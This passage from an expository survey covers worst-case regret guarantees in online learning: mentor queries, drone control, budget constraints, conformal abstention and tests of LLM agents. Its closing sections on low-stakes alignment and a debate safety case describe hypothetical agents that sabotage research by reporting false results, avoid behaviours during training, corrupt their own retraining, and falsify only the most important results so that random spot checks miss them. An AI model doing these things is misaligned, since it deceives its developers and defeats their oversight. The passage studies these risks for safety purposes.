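In this construction, the VC dimension of the class of possible mentor policies is f, which grows with the horizon. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that succeeds when the mentor's policy comes from a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension if the adversary is smoothed. Ordinary online learning is possible under the same conditions. With two actions, the algorithm works as follows:

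1. It approximates the policy class by a finite list and runs Hedge on the list to get a proposed action.
2. In a random share $p$ of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. It also asks if the context is unfamiliar, meaning that the mentor has not recommended the proposed action in any recorded context within a distance of $\varepsilon^{1/n}$.
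4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity check limits the risk of each one. With one-dimensional contexts and a million rounds, the recommended settings are $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $p=0.1$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the learner departs from the mentor's policy about $\varepsilon T=100$ times, at a risk of about 0.0001 each time, so the regret is on the order of 0.01. The learner makes about 100,000 random queries, and the familiarity check triggers on the order of 10,000 more.

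In general, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and problem parameters. An ordinary √T bound is far weaker because it allows each mistake to have a loss of 1.

However, the omitted factors include $\ln(1/\varepsilon)\ln T$, which appears in the general form of the bound and is about 127 in this example. It raises the bound from 0.01 to 1.27, more than the largest possible regret of 1. Even if all the other constants were 1, the learner would need roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds before the bound fell to 0.01. The theorem shows that a learner can become both safe and self-sufficient, but it gives no guarantee for a system that plays only a million rounds.

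### When actions are irreversible

In the model above, the learner only tries to avoid catastrophe. The later paper by Plaut and colleagues also requires it to do a task well, in an environment where each action affects the next state and the learner may never be able to leave a bad one. The paper's regret measure compares the learner with a mentor that starts from the same state and then follows a separate path, so, like policy regret, it counts the damage the learner does to its own future. If the mentor enters Heaven and the learner enters Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1.

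The proof reduces this problem to avoiding catastrophe by treating departures from the mentor's distribution of paths as potential catastrophes. Local generalization now means that the mentor's action from a similar state leads to nearly the same distribution of next states. If the total probability of departures is at most $r$, the learner's total loss exceeds the mentor's by at most about $rT$, because no round can add more than 1. A new version of the algorithm lowers $r$ to order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so the regret is of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The number of queries is of the same order as the regret.

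Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first no-regret guarantee for such environments with infinitely many states. Earlier work with mentors assumed a finite number of states, so a learner with enough time could ask about each one.

The table gives the orders for a million rounds, again leaving out constants, logarithms and the problem's parameters. The regret is a probability in the second column and a total loss, which can be as high as a million, in the last column.

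| Dimensions of the context or state | Avoiding catastrophe: regret | Avoiding catastrophe: queries | Irreversible environment: regret, and also queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 31,600 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 251,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 316,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 534,000 |

Machine-learning systems often represent an input by hundreds of numbers. With 100 dimensions, the learner in an irreversible environment would ask for help in about 93% of a million rounds. The learner starts without data, so it has to cover the whole space with queries. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples would improve the bounds considerably.

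The assumption about distances is also demanding, because the learner must measure exactly how far a new state is from those it has asked about. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem. The measure of distance must also reflect the risk. If a spot on an X-ray becomes abruptly more dangerous above 3 mm, a learner that compares spots by size will judge 2.9 mm and 3.1 mm spots to be similar even though they call for different treatment.

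Some form of generalization is still necessary. Without it, a single departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal, and the 2024 paper proves that a learner can't avoid all such departures, even with a smoothed adversary and a policy class of finite VC dimension.

Both papers also assume that the learner knows a policy class containing the mentor's policy, and that the mentor is available whenever the learner asks. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) relaxes the requirement that mentors recognise danger. A mentor must know a safe action but need not identify every catastrophic one, and intervenes with a frequency that falls towards zero. This approach still doesn't cover systems that must act before a person can respond.

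### Low regret and the worst moment

An engineer may care about how far a system ever strays from its target, whatever its average performance. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, compares this measure with regret in a simple control problem. Picture a drone that should hover at a fixed height. Its deviation $z_t$ from that height changes according to

$$z_{t+1}=\theta z_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad z_0=0.$$

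The controller chooses the correction $u_t$, and an adversary chooses the gust $w_t$ between −1 and 1. The number $\theta$ is fixed but unknown, and lies between −Δ and Δ. (Here Δ is not a gap between losses.) If $\theta=5$, an uncorrected deviation becomes five times as large each round.

Ho proves that the smallest worst-case peak that any controller can guarantee is exactly 1 + Δ, where the peak is the largest deviation at any time. The adversary needs two moves to force it:

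1. A gust moves the drone at least one unit from its target. The deviation was zero beforehand, so $\theta$ had no effect and the controller has learned nothing about it.
2. Both $\theta=\Delta$ and $\theta=-\Delta$ still fit the data. One of them pushes the drone in the same direction as the controller's next correction, or the controller makes no correction. With another gust in that direction, the deviation reaches at least Δ + 1.

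The optimal controller tracks the interval of values of $\theta$ that fit the data and acts as if the midpoint were correct. For Δ = 5, the midpoint is 0 at first, so the controller doesn't correct the first deviation of 1. In the worst case the next deviation is 6. A gust can account for only 1 of these 6 units, so $\theta$ must be 5. From then on the controller cancels the drone's own motion exactly, and the deviation never exceeds 1 again. In general, a deviation of size $|z|$ narrows $\theta$ to an interval of width at most $2/|z|$, so the adversary can't cause a large deviation without revealing a lot about $\theta$.

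This controller never moves the drone just to learn about $\theta$. If it did so by η in the first round, the worst-case peak would rise to 1 + (1 + η)Δ, which is 11 instead of 6 for Δ = 5 and η = 1. When Δ is at least 1, a controller that identifies $\theta$ in a trial phase and then keeps its estimate fixed has a worst-case peak of at least 1 + 2Δ. If its test movements from rest are never larger than the gusts, the adversary can cancel them all, and the peak has no upper limit.

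Regret is a misleading measure of safety here. Suppose first that a round has a loss of 1 if the deviation is above a threshold slightly larger than 1, and 0 otherwise. A controller that knows $\theta$ has no loss. Ho modifies the optimal controller to also make ever larger test movements in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each test adds at most three rounds of loss, so the roughly 20 tests in a million rounds add at most about 60 to the total loss. Regret therefore grows only like log T, even though the peak deviation grows without limit.

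The 0-or-1 loss doesn't measure the size of a deviation, but replacing it with a loss equal to that size doesn't solve the problem. For this loss, Ho constructs a similar controller whose regret is of order √T and whose peak deviation is still unbounded.

With this second loss, the controller with the best worst-case peak has regret proportional to T. Suppose Δ = 5, $\theta=1$, and a single gust moves the drone by 1/6. The midpoint is still 0, so the controller makes no correction and the drone stays where it is. Every value of $\theta$ between −5 and 5 could have produced this result with suitable gusts, so the controller never learns more about $\theta$. A controller that knew $\theta$ would have corrected the deviation after one round. Over a million rounds the regret is about 167,000, although the drone is never more than 1/6 from its target.

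These exact results are for a state described by a single number, which the controller sees perfectly and can correct at no cost. Ho notes that experiments can be part of an optimal strategy when the objective is a total cost. The result for the peak remains open in higher dimensions.

### When an adversary sets the constraints

A designer can also state safety as a constraint separate from the loss. But if an adversary influences the constraint, the learner may be unable to both satisfy it and achieve low regret. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proves this for constraints on long-run averages.

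The counterexample can describe a processor that must keep its average power use within a budget. In each round, the learner chooses to run fast or slow without knowing whether the next task is light or heavy. The numbers below are losses, converted from rewards.

| Speed | Loss, light task | Loss, heavy task | Power relative to budget, light task | Power relative to budget, heavy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
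| Fast | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Slow | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The benchmark is the best fixed mixture of the two speeds that would have met the budget over the whole game. If at most half the tasks are heavy, the processor can always run fast, and the loss is 0. If all of them are heavy, it can run fast only half the time, and the average loss is 0.5.

The adversary sends heavy tasks until the learner has run slowly in at least a quarter of the rounds so far. Then it sends an equal number of light tasks and starts again. A learner that never reaches that quarter ends up permanently over budget. Otherwise, half of all tasks are heavy at the end of each cycle, so always running fast would have met the budget with no loss. By then the learner has run slowly in at least an eighth of all rounds, losing at least 0.5 each time. Its regret at the end of a cycle around round 1,000,000 is therefore at least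 about 62,500.

The learner fails because it has to save power during the heavy tasks without knowing that light ones will follow. The benchmark is chosen after the whole sequence is known, so it can exceed the budget for a long time and make up for it later.

Mannor and colleagues restore the guarantee by weakening the benchmark. In this example, the new benchmark is an average loss of q/2 when a share q of the tasks is heavy, a straight line between the original values of 0 when all tasks are light and 0.5 when all are heavy. When half the tasks are heavy, the benchmark is 0.25 instead of 0. They prove that a learner can always match a benchmark of this kind and that, when there is only one constraint, no better benchmark is achievable.

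Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, instead require the comparator to meet the budget over every window of a given length. If the heavy tasks come in runs longer than this window, the comparator can run the processor fast at most half the time. With equal numbers of light and heavy tasks, its average loss is then 0.375. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) uses a stricter and now common requirement, that the comparator satisfy the constraint in every round. In this example, the average loss is again 0.375. Low regret is easier to achieve against a worse comparator, so a learner with low regret against it may still have a high loss.

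How violations are counted also matters. If a drug dose is 1 unit above the limit for half the patients and 1 unit below it for the rest, the average dose is exactly at the limit. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* adds up only the amounts above the limit, so low doses don't cancel out high ones. For a million patients, the total violation is then 500,000 units instead of 0.

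Even guarantees on this stricter total can permit a disaster, because many let it grow like √T. Over a million rounds, that again permits 1,000 violations of size 1. *Breaking the $O(\sqrt{T})$ Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* (2026) shows that in some problems the total violation can grow more slowly than √T while regret stays at order √T. Liaw and Plaut note that algorithms that never violate the constraint generally rely on a fallback policy that satisfies it by a known margin, and on a limit to how bad a violation can be in any one round.

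*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) studies constraints in an environment where an adversary helps determine the next state. Its example is a car merging into a busy lane while other drivers react to it. The adversary behaviour that most harms task performance may differ from the behaviour that most harms safety, so the usual method of combining both objectives into one weighted sum can fail. The paper's algorithm penalises violations but gives no credit for being safer than required. Under suitable conditions on the model, the algorithm's regret and total violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, where safe episodes do not offset unsafe ones in the violation total.

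In a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the algorithm kept its cost below the limit of 30. A similar algorithm without the constraint persistently exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes. The guarantee depends on conditions that are easier to meet in a simulator than on a road. It assumes that the environment returns to the same starting state after every episode, that the learner knows how the reward and the safety measure depend on states and actions, and that its uncertainty estimates are reliable. The algorithm also selects the adversary's policy during training. The bounds grow exponentially with episode length. Ganguly and colleagues leave open whether a learner can avoid all violations while its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

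## When should a deployed system be asked for a worst-case guarantee?

A regret bound that holds for every sequence of losses applies to whatever sequence a deployed system encounters, but the designer may have to accept slower learning or a weaker comparator. A worst-case guarantee is most useful when nobody can model the system's future inputs, no single mistake would be very harmful, and the system will run long enough for the bound to be informative.

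### Inputs that nobody can model

Conditions often change without warning. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a router, a program that sends each request to one of several language models. The companies that run these models sometimes update them without announcing it, which changes the quality of the answers. They also change prices, and a cut can make a different model the best value.

People react to a system, as spammers do to a filter, and the system's own choices can affect the data it receives next, as when a navigation app redirects traffic.

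A statistical guarantee needs an assumption about each of these effects, and an assumption may stop being true without anyone noticing. Exp3's bound on pseudo-regret holds without these assumptions, but as the earlier pricing example showed, a learner can have low regret even when its own choices have made its later results worse.

### Slow learning and poor comparators

Critics can reply that the guarantee is weak under the drift that motivates it. Suppose the politics headline has a mean loss of 0.2 and the sport headline 0.8, and these means swap every 100,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, always showing either headline loses an average of 0.5 per round. A learner with zero regret may therefore also lose 0.5 per round, the same as choosing at random, whereas a learner that followed the swaps would lose 0.2.

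The best fixed choice can be poor even without drift. Dai and colleagues compared two embedding models on Amazon product data and found that each retrieved good items that the other missed. A system that only matched the better model would still miss many good items.

Hard sequences may also be rare. For example, the binary search against threshold policies works only if the adversary can place contexts with ever greater precision. Protection against such sequences can also slow learning. In the earlier example of best-arm identification with 200 headlines, a learner that had to withstand an adversary needed about ten times as many rounds on random losses as one that did not.

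*PEARL* (2026) identifies a similar conflict in systems that learn users' preferences. With a low fixed exploration rate, a system works well while tastes are stable but recovers slowly when some users change their minds. A higher rate speeds up recovery but wastes choices in stable periods. The paper proposes exploring more for users whose behaviour the system has recently predicted badly.

A worst-case guarantee can be worth having even if hard sequences almost never occur in ordinary traffic, because attackers look for them and may make them common. The guarantee also sometimes adds little regret on random losses. Tsallis-INF, for example, has logarithmic pseudo-regret on such losses and still achieves the best worst-case rate. Neither argument helps with very large policy classes such as neural networks, for which the bounds are vacuous at any realistic horizon.

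### Assumptions that both sides could accept

One compromise is to assume that conditions change only a limited number of times. In the example with swapping headlines, the site could restart Exp3 every 2,000 rounds. Exp3's regret bound is about 74 for a block without a swap, or about 37,000 over 500 blocks. At most nine blocks contain a swap, and each adds at most 2,000 to the regret. The site's expected loss is therefore at most about 0.255 per round instead of 0.5. The site needs to know roughly how many swaps to expect, but not when they happen.

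Another compromise is to assume mostly random losses with a limit on the total corruption. This suits a burst of fake clicks better than a lasting change in taste. *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (2026) instead limits the number of lasting changes in mean rewards, separately for each class of actions. A site might allow many changes for news headlines and few for recipes. A similar compromise for contexts is to assume a smoothed adversary.

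All these limits are easier to defend than an assumption that nothing changes, but the designer still has to justify the numbers.

### A threshold that moves after each error

Online conformal prediction is a practical use of worst-case reasoning. In the earlier example, a language model answers if its confidence score, between 0 and 1, reaches a threshold $\tau_t$, and otherwise abstains. The designer wants the model to give wrong answers to at most a fraction α of all questions.

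Let $e_t$ be 1 if the system gave a wrong answer in round t, and 0 if it answered correctly or abstained. After each round, the system sets

$$\tau_{t+1}=\max\big(0,\;\tau_t+\eta(e_t-\alpha)\big).$$

With α = 10% and η = 0.05, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.045, and any other outcome lowers it by 0.005. Nine rounds without an error therefore cancel one error. The long-run guarantee follows in four steps:

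1. In every round, the threshold changes by at least $\eta(e_t-\alpha)$, since the floor at 0 can only raise it.
2. Adding up all rounds gives $\eta\sum_t(e_t-\alpha)\le\tau_{T+1}-\tau_1$.
3. Whenever the threshold is above 1, the system abstains and the threshold falls. It can therefore never exceed 1 + η.
4. The number of wrong answers is at most $\alpha T+(1+\eta)/\eta$.

With these settings, the last term is 21. Over 10,000 questions, the system gives at most 1,021 wrong answers, even if an adversary picks every question and the confidence scores are worthless. Although the rule is deterministic, an adversary can't exploit it the way it exploits follow the leader, because the rule can abstain and abstaining never counts as an error.

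*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) traces online conformal prediction for arbitrary data to 2021 work by Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès. In its usual form, the method outputs a conformal set, which contains every candidate answer that scores above a threshold. An error occurs when the set misses the right answer, so the safe option is to include every candidate.

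### Groups and moments

A long-run error rate can hide large differences between users. If 80% of questions are easy and the system gets 5% of them wrong, it can get 30% of the hard ones wrong and still meet a target of 10%. If everyone who asks about a rare disease asks hard questions, the guarantee does little to protect them from errors.

Errors can also cluster. The proof applies to any stretch of rounds, so the system gives at most 121 wrong answers in any 1,000 consecutive questions, but it could give 23 in a row. A larger η shortens the longest possible run of errors but makes the threshold move more after each error.

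The rate also counts errors as a share of all questions, so a system that always abstains meets any target. A system that answers 2,000 of 10,000 questions and gets half of those 2,000 wrong meets the 10% target, although its users can't trust its answers.

Yang and colleagues review several ways to strengthen the guarantee. A 2023 method from Aadyot Bhatnagar and colleagues guarantees coverage over all time intervals at once. A 2022 method from Osbert Bastani and colleagues controls errors within each of several groups, which the designer can define freely. These methods generally assume that the system learns the right answer after every round.

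### From low regret to a low error rate

When the only feedback is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the response shown, Lee and colleagues use a bandit algorithm to control the share of wrong answers among the answers given. Their loss is approximately 0 for a correct answer, α for abstaining and 1 for a wrong answer. A small extra loss for abstaining discourages unnecessary abstentions.

Low regret then implies a low error rate, because one of the available thresholds makes the system always abstain, with an average loss of α. Let $w$ be the share of rounds with a wrong answer and $b$ the share in which the system abstains. If the regret is R, then approximately

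$$w+\alpha b\;\le\;\alpha+\frac RT,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\;\le\;\alpha(1-b)+\frac RT.$$

The system answers in a fraction 1 − b of rounds, so its error rate among those answers exceeds α by at most R/((1 − b)T). This guarantee is weaker when the system rarely answers. It holds against adaptive adversaries because the regret bound does.

Lee and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 on questions from TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions. With a target error rate of 10% and 60,000 questions in random order, the error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder set and 13.8% when four-fifths did. The second rate is above the target but within the guarantee. For this many questions, with 1,000 thresholds and 95% confidence, the bound allows an error rate of about 15% even if the system answers every question.

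The differences between groups were larger. Across these mixtures and two language models, the error rate was about 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA.

In another test, a second language model chose questions to make the learner fail, based on the learner's past decisions. It first chose only hard questions, but the learner abstained more. It then mixed hard questions on which GPT-5.4 was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. The learner still kept its error rate below the 20% target over 15,000 questions. In a simulated conversation with a 10% target, the error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% for GPT-5.4 without abstention.

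For the question-answering tests, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, supplied the feedback. It agreed with human judgements on about 92% of a sample of 4,300 responses. The guarantee applies to errors as measured by this feedback, and the disagreement rate of about 8% is nearly as large as the 10% error target.

Yang and colleagues studied conformal sets when the system learns the right answer only if the set contains it. They adapted Exp3.P and averaged its results over 50 runs of 50,000 rounds each. On image classification with a target miss rate of 15%, their method approached the target even when the scoring function changed over time. A method with full feedback also approached the target, with smaller sets. The miss rate of a third method, which assumes independent data, kept falling instead of settling at the target. In a regression test where the inputs shifted after a third of the rounds,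 the adapted Exp3.P was conservative and produced larger sets.

The theorem guarantees far less than these results show. With 200 thresholds and 50,000 rounds, one term of the bound alone allows a miss rate about 36 percentage points above the target. The good performance at this horizon is therefore an empirical finding and may not carry over to other data.

### Do language-model agents have low regret?

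A language model that chooses actions from a written history is an online learner, although nobody has proved a regret bound for a commercial model. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models the losses of all actions after each round. In most tests, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, T. GPT-4 did well on the alternating sequence that defeats follow the leader, because it recognised the pattern. When the researchers added noise to the pattern, or put the high loss on whichever action GPT-4 currently favoured, they could no longer rule out regret proportional to T.

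Transformers, the networks behind these models, can in principle run a no-regret algorithm. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that carries the logarithm of each expert's weight from round to round. Its attention mechanism exponentiates and normalises these numbers, as Hedge does. However, ordinary training does not necessarily produce such a network.

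Targeted training can lower regret. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned models on their own lowest-regret runs. The table shows the regret of Gemma-2-9b, a small open model, over 50 rounds with three actions and full information. Each cell gives the average regret across 50 runs, followed by the highest. The last column is for a standard no-regret algorithm from the same family as Hedge.

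| Rewards | Before training | After training | Standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 20.6; 137 | 20.5; 93 | 28.0; 50 |
| Uniform | 28.5; 227 | 12.1; 122 | 38.9; 55 |
| Sine-shaped trend | 18.0; 187 | 13.3; 140 | 12.3; 54 |

After training, the model had lower average regret than the standard algorithm in two of the three settings, but its worst runs were still about two to three times as bad. The average alone would have hidden this weakness, which a worst-case guarantee is meant to rule out.

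Tests from 2026 mostly measure how well agents adapt, and in several of them the agents stuck to early choices. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), DeepSeek, Gemini-2.5 and GPT-4.1 chose between two options with fixed success rates of 75% and 25%. At their least random settings, they picked the better option at least 95% of the time but switched after only 1–10% of failures. This persistence works well as long as the better option stays the same.

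Misleading option names can also increase a model's regret. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) compared helpful and misleading names. With three abstract options, Qwen3-32B's normalised regret after nine turns was 0.00 with helpful names and 0.79 with misleading ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly every option, and its regret rose only from 0.13 to 0.27. A seller, or anyone else who can name the options, may therefore be able to steer some models without changing any loss.

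In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) tested what happens when an agent's reliable tools silently stop working and equivalent ones start. The score is found by taking the share of calls that go to the reliable tools after each change and multiplying these shares together. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14, partly because it kept calling several groups of tools at once, which usually still completed the task. When told to reuse whatever worked last and switch after a failure, it scored 0.86. The same instruction raised DeepSeek-v4-pro's score from 0.38 to 0.74 but hardly helped two weaker models. This rule suits occasional changes, but an adversary could defeat it by making the last successful tool fail each time.

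Agents also struggle in richer environments. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed a computer environment but kept the goal the same, and agents did substantially worse. The agents often saw evidence of the change but didn't work out its cause. In *AdaExploreBench* (October 2026), agents had to notice changes in hidden rules. In 17.7% of episodes, the only change they missed was the reversal of a known factor's effect, and in 4.1% it was the replacement of one factor by another.

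In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had models bet on a season of English football. Every model lost money on average over five runs, and the best, GPT-5.4, lost 8% of its starting money. The rules required a bet on every match day but allowed bets of a penny. An agent that always bet a penny would have lost almost nothing, so even GPT-5.4 had an average regret of about 8% against this policy. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% made it hard to profit, but agents could still have bet less.

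Developers have since released stronger models, which may not fail in these ways. None of the 2026 tests measures regret over a long game against an adversary that adapts to the agent, so they can't replace a guarantee for that case.

### Low-stakes alignment

Online guarantees also appear in arguments about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) defines a setting as low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so that people care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

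In such a setting, developers can keep training the system while it is in use. New situations will cause errors, but training can correct them before much harm builds up. Christiano uses this case to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of preventing rare disasters.

For example, suppose a coding assistant makes 1,000 changes a day, and its developers need a week to notice a new fault and remove it by retraining. The fault can then affect up to 7,000 changes. The setting is low-stakes if the company could tolerate any 7,000 bad changes, but not if a single change could disable the retraining process or give the assistant control of the company's servers.

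The argument therefore holds only if the training signal identifies bad behaviour, including behaviour that looks good to a hurried reviewer, and training finds a better model quickly, which corresponds to low regret. The system must also be unable to corrupt its own training or cause irreversible harm before the correction arrives. Where a single decision can be catastrophic, a designer needs other protection, such as the mentor in the previous section.

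### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds on a similar idea. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. People may be unable to check the agent's work directly, so developers train the agent through debate, in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers and a judge decides who is right.

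The argument rests on four claims:

1. **The agent has become good at the debate game.** Training must have explored enough strategies. An agent that deliberately avoids some behaviour during training could prevent its developers from reinforcing or correcting that behaviour.
2. **Good performance in the game implies that the agent is mostly honest.** Judges must be able to recognise the better argument, and a dishonest debater must not be able to win with a flawed argument that nobody can refute in time.
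3. **The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.** Developers continue the debate training on the agent's real work, so that it adapts to new kinds of task.
4. **The deployment can tolerate some errors.** No small number of dishonest answers may be enough to cause severe harm.

Online learning is mainly relevant to the third claim. If continued training has low regret, the agent's average debate performance stays close to that of the best available model, even as its tasks change. Drawing a conclusion about honesty from this also requires the second claim. No existing theorem gives a useful regret bound for training a large neural network, so developers would have to support the third claim with experiments.

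The fourth claim is demanding because the agent may influence where its errors fall. Suppose it produces 10,000 results and the developers use debate to check a random 1% of them. An agent that falsifies only the 50 most important results is honest on 99.5% of them, and there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 is checked. The deployment must therefore tolerate the worst 50 errors the agent could choose, unless the developers check the most important results more often.
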